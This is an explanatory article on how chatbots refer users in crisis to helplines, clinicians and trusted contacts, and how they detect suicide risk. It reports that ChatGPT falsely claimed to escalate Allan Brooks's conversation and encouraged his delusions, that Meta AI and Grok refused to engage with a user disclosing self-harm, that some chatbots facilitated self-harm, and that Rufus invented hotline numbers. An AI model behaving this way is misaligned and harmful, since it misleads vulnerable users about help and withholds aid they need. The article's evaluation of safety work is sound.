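# Bringing third parties into chatbot conversations: referrals, human escalation, second opinions and source links

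## What it means to bring in a third party

A conversation with a chatbot normally has two parties, the user and the chatbot. A third party is any person, service, model or document that the chatbot brings in from outside, such as a crisis line, a relative, a doctor, a second chatbot or a web page. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from mental health, where chatbots already play a large role that few of their makers planned. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, says one in three people have used a chatbot for emotional support, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*.

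Suppose a user tells an assistant that they cannot go on. An assistant with no outside help can only keep talking. One that can refer the user to a crisis line gives the number (988 in the United States), and the user decides whether to call. If the user has already named a sister as a trusted contact, the company behind the chatbot can message her and ask her to check in. A telehealth service with a clinician on duty can bring that clinician directly into the chat. If the same user also asks whether it is safe to stop taking their antidepressants, a doctor could read the drafted answer before it is sent. A second model could also answer the question separately so that the system can compare the two answers, or the assistant could link to a health service's page about coming off the drug.

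Without such an arrangement, what the user writes may reach nobody. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes how Sophie Rottenberg, 29, confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, but they assumed it was because she was looking for a job.

### Six ways of doing it

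A **referral** tells the user about outside help and leaves them to make contact. It is the easiest form to provide, and nearly every chatbot uses it, but it can offer less help than it seems to. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) point out in *AI and Suicide Prevention* that "call 988" is not a safety plan, which in clinical practice is a document that patient and clinician write together, listing warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact.

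In a **warm handoff**, the current helper connects the user directly to the next one. The term comes from health care, where a family doctor might walk a patient down the corridor and introduce them to the counsellor. Saltz and Leibowicz leave open whether a chatbot can do anything that counts as "warm".

**Escalation** means passing a case to a human who then acts on it, whether or not the user contacts that person. A chatbot that only says it has escalated a case has not brought in a third party. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) examines more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, whose delusions about saving the world the chatbot had encouraged for nearly a month. When Brooks wanted to report this to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, the chatbot replied that it was going to "escalate this conversation internally" and that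 his distress had triggered a moderation flag. Adler counts these statements among the chatbot's false promises.

A design has a **clinician in the loop** when a licensed clinician monitors conversations, contacts users or approves advice. This overlaps with escalation, since a nurse who reads flagged chats and phones the user does both. When the clinician's role is to approve advice, the user may never communicate with them.

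The remaining two are mostly about whether an answer is right. A **second opinion** is an answer to the same question from another model or person, sought to check the first. A **source link** points from a claim to a document where the user can check it.

The labels matter less than who makes contact, what information passes to the third party, and whether the user can refuse.

| Form | Who makes contact | What information passes | Can the user refuse? |
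|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | The user | Only what the user chooses to tell | Yes, by doing nothing |
| Warm handoff | The assistant or the service behind it | Often a summary or the conversation itself | Usually, before the transfer |
| Escalation | The human who receives the case | A notice, or the flagged messages | Often only beforehand, by not opting in |
| Clinician in the loop | The clinician, or nobody if they only approve drafts | The conversation or the drafted answer | Mainly by not using the service |
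| Second opinion | The system or the user | The question, sometimes with the first answer | They can ignore it, if they know of it |
| Source link | The user, by opening it | Nothing from the conversation | Yes |

The forms that leave the user most in control work only if the user acts. Even then, the user may lose control after the first step. Saltz and Leibowicz note that a crisis line may call the police if its staff judge the danger imminent, and that some people avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary stay in a psychiatric hospital. Partnership on AI, the nonprofit they wrote for, lists handoffs for people who do not want one among the field's key challenges.

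Saltz and Leibowicz's primer compares six developers' policies on suicide and self-harm as of February 2026. All but the Chinese company DeepSeek had some public policy. Most agreed on giving users crisis resources, but they differed on what should happen next. Google's policy was for Gemini to answer high-risk prompts with crisis information and not continue the conversation, while OpenAI had ChatGPT respond with empathy and offer grounding exercises, which turn a person's attention to their surroundings. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to the police or directly to human support. In May, OpenAI added Trusted Contact, an optional feature that alerts someone the user has named (NPR, *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026).

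One person whom Saltz and Leibowicz consulted suggested that a chatbot might take the more modest role of a "gatekeeper". Suicide prevention programmes train ordinary people as gatekeepers, who don't provide treatment but ask someone directly about suicidal thoughts, persuade them to accept help and refer them to it.

### From need to benefit

All of these designs depend on the same six steps. Someone has a need, the system or the user detects it, and the assistant offers a third party. The user then takes up the offer, which researchers measure as uptake, the share of people offered a third party who make use of it. Next comes contact, meaning that somebody answers the phone or the user reads the page. Finally, the contact has to benefit the person in need. If one step fails, the later ones can't happen, however well they were designed.

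Losses at each step of a referral compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system detects 80% of the users in need and offers a referral to 80% of those. Of the people who get the offer, 10% call, 80% of the callers get through, and 80% of those conversations help. Out of 1,000 people in need, about 41 benefit. A perfect detector would raise that to 51, while doubling the share of people who call to 20% would raise it to 82.

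Developers' own figures tend to cover only the early steps of a referral. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 model gave the desired kind of response in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. These figures cover detecting the risk and offering help, but the announcement doesn't report how many users went on to call a helpline or how they fared.

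A chatbot can fail to offer outside help even when the user obviously needs it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations in which people had sunk into delusions while talking to a chatbot. After users expressed suicidal or self-harm thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside resources in 56.4% of cases. In 9.9%, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. These conversations had already gone badly wrong, so the rates for ordinary users could be quite different.

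Some forms of third-party involvement require someone other than the user to act. When a company alerts the user's sister, the user doesn't have to do anything that night, but the sister has to see the message and decide to call. A source link also depends on a series of steps. For it to correct an error in an answer, something has to make the user doubt the answer, there has to be a link, and the user has to open it, find the relevant passage and change their mind.

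### The same losses in ordinary care

Psychiatry has had a similar model since 1980, when David Goldberg and Peter Huxley published their account of how people get from distress to specialist treatment. Their model has five levels separated by four filters. Level 1 is everyone in the community with a common mental disorder, mostly depression and anxiety. The filters are the decision to see a doctor (which leads to level 2), the doctor's recognition of the disorder (level 3), referral to specialist mental health services (level 4), and admission to hospital (level 5).

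*The Goldberg–Huxley model of the pathway to psychiatric care* (Huxley, Krayer and colleagues, 2023) restates the model's original estimates. Out of every 1,000 people in a year, 250 had a disorder, and 230 of them consulted their general practitioner. The doctors recognised a disorder in 140, and only 17 reached a mental health professional, about 7% of those who were ill. The other 233 did not all need a specialist, and Huxley and colleagues are wary of treating a diagnosis as proof that someone needs treatment. But a doctor had already recognised a disorder in most of those 233 people.

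The figure of 230 was probably too high. Later surveys measured both levels at once, and Huxley and colleagues call the assumption behind the figure "optimistic". They reviewed 31 papers, with data collected from more than 312,000 people between 2000 and 2019, and found that consultation rates ranged from 2.7% of the population in China to 13.0% in Europe. They concluded that the first filter had hardly changed since 1980. People with more severe symptoms pass through it more easily, and women often consult at twice the rate of men, although men die by suicide more often.

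Chatbot users have already disclosed their problem before any doctor is involved. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed 202 people with recent mental health problems and found that they most often turned to AI because they expected disclosure to have bad consequences, not because they couldn't get care. If that holds more widely, chatbots reach many people who would have stopped at the first filter. It also means that offering them human help confronts them with what they were avoiding, so high uptake would be surprising.

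The model does not fit chatbot conversations perfectly. It describes common disorders over a year, whereas *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) defines a mental health crisis as a moment when distress overwhelms a person's ability to cope. Huxley and colleagues also repeat an older criticism that the model largely leaves out people who skip levels. A user who goes from a chatbot to a crisis counsellor in two minutes skips most of the levels.

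### How many people, and how many false alarms

In the best-known estimates of how common these conversations are, published in October 2025, OpenAI put the share of weekly active users whose conversations include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent at 0.15%. It estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* cites the first figure alongside the 800 million people then using ChatGPT each week, which works out to 1.2 million people.

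The user base has grown since. In December 2026 the Chinese news site DoNews relayed a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT had passed 1.2 billion weekly users (*ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*). If the share were still 0.15%, that would be 1.8 million people a week on one company's product. It is unclear whether the share has changed. NPR was still using the 2025 data in September 2026, and OpenAI had warned that its estimates might change materially as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour changed. The percentage is also based only on what people type, so it misses people in danger who never say so, and it may include alarming messages written as fiction.

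A share that small makes detection harder than it sounds, and four terms explain why. The base rate is the share of true cases in the whole population. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. (OpenAI uses the machine-learning words, recall for sensitivity and precision for positive predictive value.) Take a million users, OpenAI's 0.15% as the base rate, and an imaginary detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity:

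| | True cases | Non-cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The detector misses only one true case in ten, but its positive predictive value is 12%. About seven of every eight flags are false alarms, because true cases are so rare that the 1% of other users it wrongly flags outnumber the 90% of true cases it catches. Catching every true case would raise the value only to 13%, while raising specificity to 99.9% would raise it to 57%. The population matters as much as the detector. In an app for psychiatric patients where 15% of users were true cases, 94% of the flags from the detector in the table would be correct.

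The definition of a true case is also a choice. The table counts anyone whose messages show suicidal planning or intent. Such planning or intent is far more common than death by suicide, which nobody can predict with any certainty. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over a couple of years.

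The harm from a false alarm depends on the third party. A needless call to the user's parents or the police does much more harm than a needless referral, which only makes the user glance at a phone number. Human reviewers are also scarce. The imaginary detector would raise about 13.6 million flags a week across 1.2 billion users, and some 12 million of them would be false. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the group that reads ChatGPT's disturbing messages as tiny and already unable to keep up.

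## Deciding when to bring someone in

A trigger is the event or score that makes a system bring in a third party. Sometimes the trigger is a request from the user. Otherwise the system has to infer the need from a questionnaire, the user's messages or the answer to a direct question, and each method identifies different people.

### Five triggers

A request is the easiest trigger to act on, because the user has already recognised the problem and wants help. But relying on requests misses people who don't ask, such as those who chose a chatbot because they feared the consequences of telling a human, and those who don't know they are ill. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, point out that someone in a manic or paranoid state may come to discuss a grandiose plan or a persecutor without thinking about their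 mental health.

A chatbot can use a questionnaire to screen every user for suicidal thoughts. In the last item of the PHQ-9, a standard nine-item depression questionnaire, people rate how often in the past two weeks they have thought of hurting themselves or felt they would be better off dead, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, used this item in Sona, a mental-health chatbot, and alerted clinicians to any score above zero. This set off alerts for 13% of a first group of 624 users and 20.5% of a second group of 650, whom the researchers had selected for at least mild depression or anxiety.

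Item 9 raises too many alerts because passive thoughts of death count as much as active thoughts of suicide. Sona's clinicians reached fewer than half of the people behind the alerts. Of those they reached, 75 completed a more specific set of screening questions, and only one reported current thoughts of suicide. Questionnaire answers also go out of date. In the second group, the number of people with at least one alert grew from 133 to 172 over the next 30 days, through later questionnaires and messages to the chatbot.

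A classifier can check every message as it arrives. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, describes classifiers that were already running in 2017, before today's language models, on Koko, an online service whose users help each other through stressful situations. The system labelled each post "crisis" or "not crisis" within 44 milliseconds. If its confidence was above 0.95, the label stood. Otherwise, three trained moderators judged the post, usually within two minutes. On a sample of more than 10,000 posts that people had labelled, the classifiers missed about a third of the crisis posts (a sensitivity of 0.64) and wrongly flagged 2% of the others (a specificity of 0.98).

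Language models have improved on that, but a single message still limits what any detector can know. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues tested five models, none among the strongest available now, on 2,046 single messages. Several of the models responded reliably to explicit disclosures of a crisis, but all five handled indirect or ambiguous signals poorly. A remark that life is pointless may be a figure of speech or a warning, and often only the surrounding conversation shows which.

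After each conversation ends, Sona uses Claude Opus 4.7 to read the whole transcript and check for risk. The model uses stored memories and summaries of earlier conversations to interpret the transcript, but it can raise an alert only if the current conversation contains evidence of risk. Glasner and colleagues tested the detector on CRADLE-Dialogue, a set of conversations labelled by four clinical experts. It flagged all 58 dialogues in which the experts had found ongoing active suicidal thoughts, and wrongly flagged 2 of 309 clear non-cases.

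ASTRA, a separate monitoring tool, did equally well on 100 test dialogues written by clinicians. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) reports that it found every dialogue in which the user indicated thoughts of self-harm, with no false alarms. It caught only 74% of the cases in which the chatbot responded badly to such thoughts. Sona waits for the full transcript, so the user may have left by the time the alert goes out.

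The remaining trigger is a question from the assistant. Sona is instructed to ask users directly about their safety when indirect warning signs occur together, such as hopelessness, giving possessions away or sudden calm after depression. If the user answers truthfully, this can resolve an ambiguity that rereading the conversation cannot.

Koko's experience suggests caution when someone says they are not in crisis. After flagging a post, its system asked the person whether they were in crisis, and 34.5% said they were not. About half of these said the system had got it wrong, and the rest said they had been writing about someone else. Jaroszewski and colleagues had expected fewer than 10% of the flags to be false. They followed up some hours later, as part of a trial of a message encouraging people to use crisis services. Among those who replied, 41% of the people who had said the system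 was wrong had used a crisis service, as had 48% of those who had said they were writing about someone else. Some of the second group may have been seeking help for a friend, but that doesn't explain why people in the first group used these services.

### A fast filter and a slow check

A detector that flags more messages catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, therefore uses two detectors in sequence. The first is a fast model that works on embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the meaning of a text. It flags messages liberally so that it misses as few true cases as possible. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages and filters out the false alarms. If it confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot more closely for up to five turns.

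An invented example shows why this works. Suppose the first model flags 98% of true cases and 5% of everyone else, and the second confirms 95% of the true cases it receives and 2% of the false ones. Together they would have a sensitivity of 0.98 × 0.95, or 93%, and would wrongly flag only 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%, of people not at risk. In a population of a million with 1,500 true cases, the slow second model would have to examine about 51,000 people instead of a million. It would confirm about 2,400 of them, and 58% of those alerts would be right. The drawback is that the second stage can lower sensitivity but not raise it, because both models must flag a true case.

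Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, examined how Ash performed in 20,000 real conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot. The team had another language model check each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Psychologists read the conversations where this model found signs and Ash's classifier had not.

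| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the auditing model | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also caught by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed as real cases | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Real cases where the chatbot gave crisis resources anyway | 42 | 35 | 77 |

The two-stage classifier therefore missed at least 80 real cases. Even if all 456 conversations it caught were real cases, it found only 85% of the real cases the auditing model had flagged. The chatbot itself gave out crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed cases. The other three all involved self-injury without suicidal intent.

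One user had explained to Ash a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but the chatbot recognised the code and offered crisis resources. A detector and a chatbot that fail on different conversations can each catch cases the other misses, which two copies of the same detector could not do.

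Stamatis and colleagues call their figure for complete failures a lower bound because the psychologists read only what the auditing model had flagged, so any case that both it and the classifier missed wasn't counted. In December, the researchers also raised the threshold for flagging a conversation from one positive reading in four to three in four, which probably explains part of the drop in flagged conversations. Because nobody reviewed the conversations in which the classifier had fired, the audit can't show how many of Ash's banners were false alarms.

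### How many alerts would be right

Most of Sona's alerts would be wrong in a general population of chatbot users, even though its results on the CRADLE dialogues were close to perfect. In the earlier example of a million users, 1,500 (OpenAI's 0.15%) are at risk. With its measured sensitivity of 100%, Sona would flag all 1,500. Its specificity was 307 out of 309, or 99.4%, so it would also flag 2 in every 309 of the other users, or about 6,460 people. Of the roughly 7,960 alerts, 19% would be right.

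The estimate is also loose, because it depends on just two errors in 309 dialogues. The 95% confidence interval for specificity, meaning the range of true values reasonably compatible with the test, runs from 97.7% to 99.8%. Those limits sound close together, yet they lead to very different workloads:

| Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
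| 97.7% (lower limit) | 1,500 | 22,970 | 6% |
| 99.4% (as measured) | 1,500 | 6,460 | 19% |
| 99.8% (upper limit) | 1,500 | 2,000 | 43% |

Sensitivity again has little effect on the share of correct alerts. At the lower limit for sensitivity, 93.8%, the detector would miss 93 of the 1,500 people at risk, but the share of correct alerts would fall only to 18%.

Real conversations would probably be harder to classify than those in the test. Glasner and colleagues compared clear cases with "strict negatives", dialogues containing neither a confirmed crisis nor a signal serious enough for an alert. They left out the ambiguous dialogues in between, which are likely the hardest for a detector or a clinician to judge. Their results are also per dialogue, while OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of users over a week. A detector has five chances to be wrong about someone who has five conversations in a week.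 If every user had that many and the detector's errors were independent, false alerts would rise to about 32,000 and fewer than 5% of alerts would be right.

Koko's positive predictive value would fall in the same way. It was 0.90 on the labelled posts, but the published figures together imply that about one in six of those posts was a crisis post. If the base rate were 0.15%, about 5% of the same classifiers' flags would be correct.

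### Testing detection before release

Finished transcripts can test whether a detector identifies risk, but they can't show what a chatbot would have done to draw that risk out, because the conversation is already over. VERA-MH, an open-source safety test from the mental-health company Spring Health, avoids this problem by having a language model play the user.

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 personas that differ in age, circumstances, history of suicidal thoughts and willingness to disclose them. Thirty each are at high, medium and low risk, and ten are controls with no risk. The recommended test runs two conversations per persona, each up to 30 turns long. Early versions of the simulated users wrote long, grammatical messages and thanked the chatbot profusely, so the developers told the model playing them to write more like the persona and to leave if the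 conversation was getting nowhere.

Another model then judges each conversation by answering up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, starting with those about the most serious failures. The answers produce ratings on five dimensions: whether the chatbot detects potential risk, confirms it by asking, guides the user to human care, converses supportively and respects the limits of an AI. The score depends only on the chatbot's text, so a product gets no credit for a banner or for a nurse who phones the user, even if these would have made up for a poor reply.

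*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked the judge against six clinicians, who rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, and the judge agreed with their consensus at 0.81. The chatbots were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all since superseded. In half of the conversations, the judge found a high potential for harm because the chatbot had failed to confirm whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. The chatbots often did not ask the user directly at all.

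The simulated users were less convincing than the ratings. Bentley and colleagues told each simulated user how openly to disclose suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' impression of that openness matched the instruction only 36.5% of the time. Suicidal people who disclose little are the hardest to detect, so a test that can't reliably imitate them may make a chatbot look safer than it is.

The best-known outside test of a consumer product used written cases instead. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, advises people on how urgently to seek medical care (triage). In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues wrote 60 short cases and varied details such as the patient's race and sex to get 960 responses. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health advised seeing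 a doctor within 24 to 48 hours rather than going to an emergency department.

That percentage comes from only four cases covering two conditions, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. The asthma cases account for 28 of the 33 errors. A further 128 responses to textbook emergencies such as stroke contained no such errors.

Part of the 52% may also reflect the researchers' test format, which made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six other models on the basic versions of the same cases. In the original format, the models under-triaged the four emergency cases in 17% of responses. When they answered in their own words, the rate was 50%, but every response counted as a failure recommended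 same-day care, which the scoring placed in the 24-to-48-hour category. The study did not test ChatGPT Health, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health's answers were safe, but it does show that a headline rate like this one can depend heavily on the answer format and the scoring.

Their criticism doesn't apply to Ramaswamy and colleagues' other finding, about the banner that links users to the 988 crisis line. The banner appeared in four of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought about a method than for patients who had one in mind, although the latter are usually in greater danger.

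In one pair of cases, the patient was a 27-year-old man who had thought of a specific method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when he described only his symptoms, and in none of the 16 when the message also included normal blood test results. The written advice was the same in both cases: to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. Evidently, something other than the danger he was in determined whether the banner appeared. This inconsistency also means that users can't know when to rely on the safeguard.

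A newer test of psychiatric cases gives a more favourable picture of what chatbots can recognise. Weilnhammer and colleagues gave 15 chatbots a message describing each of 112 cases, with all the relevant facts included. The chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies, always by recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours. They often recognised that the person was deteriorating badly but chose the lower level of urgency because there was no active suicidal intent or violence. They rated their confidence as high in all 23 of these errors, so triggering human review on low confidence would have missed them. Real users seldom supply every relevant fact in one message, and the test does not show how well the chatbots would have asked for what was missing.

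### Long conversations

Detection gets harder as a conversation grows. A detector that sees only the latest message misses the context that gives it meaning, as happened with the Ash user's private code. Reading the entire transcript restores that context but makes a brief disclosure harder to find, a task Szoke and colleagues compare to looking for a needle in a haystack. Belli and colleagues add that users may mention suicidal thoughts only in passing and after many turns. They also note that a reply that is harmless once can become harmful when the chatbot keeps repeating it and never addresses the risk.

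False alarms also accumulate. If a detector wrongly flagged one harmless message in 1,000, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag almost 10% of harmless conversations that were 100 messages long. A developer can lower that rate by requiring stronger evidence before the detector flags a message, but it will then miss more of the faint signals.

Nobody knows how steep the decline is in ordinary use, because the test conversations end early. VERA-MH conversations last at most 30 turns, and ASTRA's longest dialogues were meant to last about 60, while Allan Brooks's exchanges with ChatGPT ran to more than a million words. A system like Sona's also has difficulty with danger that builds up over separate conversations, because it can't raise an alert without new evidence in the current one.

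### Missed cases and false alarms

A missed case can end in a death, which is a reason to set every trigger low. VERA-MH's scoring favours low triggers because it rates a failure to recognise risk as having high potential for harm and a false alarm as only suboptimal. That weighting is reasonable for a chatbot whose only response is to ask a question or show a phone number.

Whether an alert is worth acting on depends on which third party it brings in. If p is the share of alerts that are right, acting on every alert does more good than harm when p × (benefit of acting on a true case) is greater than (1 − p) × (harm of acting on a false one). For Sona, p is 19%, so there are 4.3 false alerts for each true one, and the benefit has to be more than 4.3 times the harm. At the lower confidence limit for specificity, it has to be more than 15 times the harm. Showing a phone number on the screen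 probably passes both tests, but a police visit may pass neither, so a system that can do both needs a much higher threshold for involving the police.

Even a mild response has drawbacks. Szoke and colleagues give the example of a depressed person who wants to talk through their hopelessness but gets a list of resources every time they mention it, and so never has the conversation that might have helped.

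People can also learn what sets off an alert. Sona told its users before the questionnaire that worrying answers could lead to a call from a clinician. Glasner and colleagues think this may have led some users to under-report suicidal thoughts, and that some of those who never answered the phone may have been avoiding the call. Neither group's size is known. If users hide what they feel, a detector becomes less sensitive in practice while its benchmark score stays the same, because the people in benchmark dialogues have nothing to fear from an alert. Responding intrusively to false alarms can therefore lead to more missed cases later. Keeping the rules secret would not solve this for long, and it would prevent users from deciding what they are willing to risk.

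Glasner and colleagues suggest a graduated design that reserves direct contact from a clinician for the most serious disclosures. This requires the system to tell moderate risk from severe risk, which chatbots have done poorly. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies, mostly of older models, and found that chatbots agreed adequately with experts at the extremes of suicide risk but not in between. The newer chatbots tested by Weilnhammer and colleagues chose the right level of urgency for only 19.6% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week. Across all levels, 97% of their errors overstated the urgency, so a graduated system that relied on their judgment would still send clinicians many people who didn't need them.

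## Giving a crisis-line referral

Most chatbots give a crisis-line number once a trigger has fired, but a chatbot can recognise a crisis and still refer the user badly. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on 718 conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it left out at least one action the clinicians had specified, such as naming the right crisis service.

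### Which service, and in which country

Trained staff or volunteers on a crisis line listen, help the caller stay safe and suggest longer-term care. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* tells people who need urgent medical care to call an emergency number instead, and advises against using crisis lines for regular therapy or legal advice. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* recommends writing a safety plan at a calmer moment, using a free tool from the nonprofit Koko that takes about five minutes.

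Offering many resources at once makes it harder to choose one. Saltz and Leibowicz reproduce a chatbot reply that names five services, an international directory and three kinds of people to talk to. Ashleigh Golden, chief clinical officer of the student health company Wayhaven, recommends offering a few local options that the user can click on. She told The Verge that people in acute distress may be unable to troubleshoot and may give up.

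A crisis-line number is also useless if it doesn't work where the user lives. In a study published in August 2025, Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski tested 24 mental-health chatbots and five general ones, including ChatGPT and Gemini. They based their messages on the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard clinical tool, starting with "I feel very depressed" and ending with a statement that the user was about to attempt suicide. None of the 29 chatbots met the criteria for an adequate response. Fifteen met looser criteria for a marginal one, and the other 14 were inadequate.

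Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) reports that 23 of the 29 chatbots suggested emergency care, but 18 of those first gave numbers for another country. Pichowicz told Science in Poland that only slightly more than half gave the correct local number even after being told where the user was. Most of the 29 were specialist apps, and all of the results predate the current models, so they are weak evidence of how the leading chatbots behave now.

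In December 2025, Hart ran a simpler test on more of the big products for *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*, an article in The Verge. Hart sent each chatbot the same message from London, describing thoughts of self-harm and asking for a crisis line number. ChatGPT and Gemini gave British numbers straight away. Claude, Character.AI and DeepSeek gave American ones, though some added a few international numbers or asked for a location. Grok refused to engage but pointed to an international suicide prevention association, and sometimes urged Hart to buy a subscription. Meta AI refused repeatedly, then gave numbers for Florida when Hart removed the mention of self-harm.

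The worst reply came from Replika, a companion app that offers users an artificial friend or partner. It ignored the disclosure and asked how Hart had come up with its name. It gave British numbers only when Hart repeated the request. Hart names the products but not the models behind them. Because one journalist ran the test with one prompt, it shows that these failures happen but not how often.

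Some of the products have changed since. Meta blamed a technical glitch, and Meta AI gave local resources when Hart tried again. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude in March and found that users could call or text 988 directly from the product.

Some wrong numbers belong to real hotlines in another country, but a model can also make one up. In Futurism's test of Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus often gave wrong hotline numbers, including some with the wrong number of digits. A language model writes a phone number by predicting likely text, so the number may not exist.

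A maintained directory avoids that problem. ThroughLine, a company that supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic, keeps a verified list of helplines in more than 170 countries. Both companies choose from the list based on the user's location, so a user in Britain might see the Samaritans and one in Japan might see Life Link. Because the companies share a supplier, an outdated entry could mislead users of both products. If a chatbot doesn't know the user's location, the experts Hart consulted recommend that it ask before giving any number.

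### Call, text, banner or reply

Someone who can't face a phone call, or who would be overheard making one, may still be willing to type, so many crisis lines offer texting or online chat. A second channel also helps when the first is busy. In April 2026, Google's *An update on our mental health work* introduced a "one-touch" card in Gemini that connects users to a hotline by phone, text, chat or website.

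The app shows the card separately from Gemini's reply. Claude's equivalent is a banner, which Anthropic described in December 2025. A classifier, a small AI model separate from Claude, scans active conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and for fiction about these subjects. When it flags a conversation, the app shows a banner with ways to chat with a trained person, call a helpline or find services in the user's country.

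A banner takes its phone numbers from a directory and can appear even when the chatbot's own reply is poor, but it doesn't respond to what the user said. It can also contradict the reply. When Hart retested Ash, the mental-health chatbot with the two-stage detector, Ash's reply still recommended the American 988 line while a pop-up showed the correct British services.

After Anthropic's banner is shown, it doesn't reappear for about two hours. This spares users from seeing it after every message, but if someone sets it off while writing a sad short story and discloses their own suicidal thoughts an hour later, no new banner will appear, and Claude will have to make the referral in its reply. A safe design needs both the banner and referrals in Claude's replies, with the replies drawing on the same directory as the banner.

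The table compares the main products. The entries for Meta AI, Replika and Character.AI come from Hart's test and the companies' statements to Hart, while the others come mostly from the companies' own pages.

| Product | How it presents crisis lines | Which country's lines | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A message such as "Help is available", with one-click contact | ThroughLine's, by location | ChatGPT responds with empathy and may offer grounding exercises |
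| Claude | A banner, the reply or both | ThroughLine's, by location | Claude remains supportive and encourages human contact |
| Gemini | A one-touch card in a crisis, and a milder "Help is available" panel for other mental-health topics | British ones in Hart's test | Once used, the card stays on screen as the conversation continues |
| Meta AI | The reply | Local ones, after a fix | Meta's statement doesn't cover this |
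| Replika | The reply | British ones, on the second request | Replika offered to stay while Hart made contact |
| Character.AI | The reply | American ones, with more international changes promised | The company's statement doesn't cover this |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic passes the conversation to the helpline, so the user has to explain everything again. Both companies' help pages suggest an opening sentence for people who don't know how to begin.

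*Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* (Knysh and Pohrebniak, 2026) scores these choices out of 65 points: 24 for the range of crises an app covers and the support it offers for each, 13 for hotlines and emergency services, 12 for ease of access, 6 for clear content, 4 for location and language, 3 for technical accessibility and 3 for telling users about the features in advance. Raters check observable features, such as how many taps it takes to reach a hotline and whether the information is available offline. They count taps because people in crisis often have tunnel vision and find decisions hard, so each extra step makes them more likely to give up.

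Three psychologists used the framework to score Wysa, Youper, Flourish, Earkick, Replika and Ash in December 2025 and January 2026. The apps' average scores ranged from 13.0 to 40.3. Wysa did best, but no app reached the "good" category. Several apps sent users to outside websites for essential information, and some of the links were broken. The raters agreed closely, but two of them developed the framework, and one of those two works for Elomia Health, a mental-health company.

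The weights are also debatable. Location and language count for less than clear content, though correct routing earns some credit under hotlines. Clear instructions don't help users if the number is for another country. A high score would show that users can find help in the app, but not that using it made anyone better off.

### Whether the conversation continues

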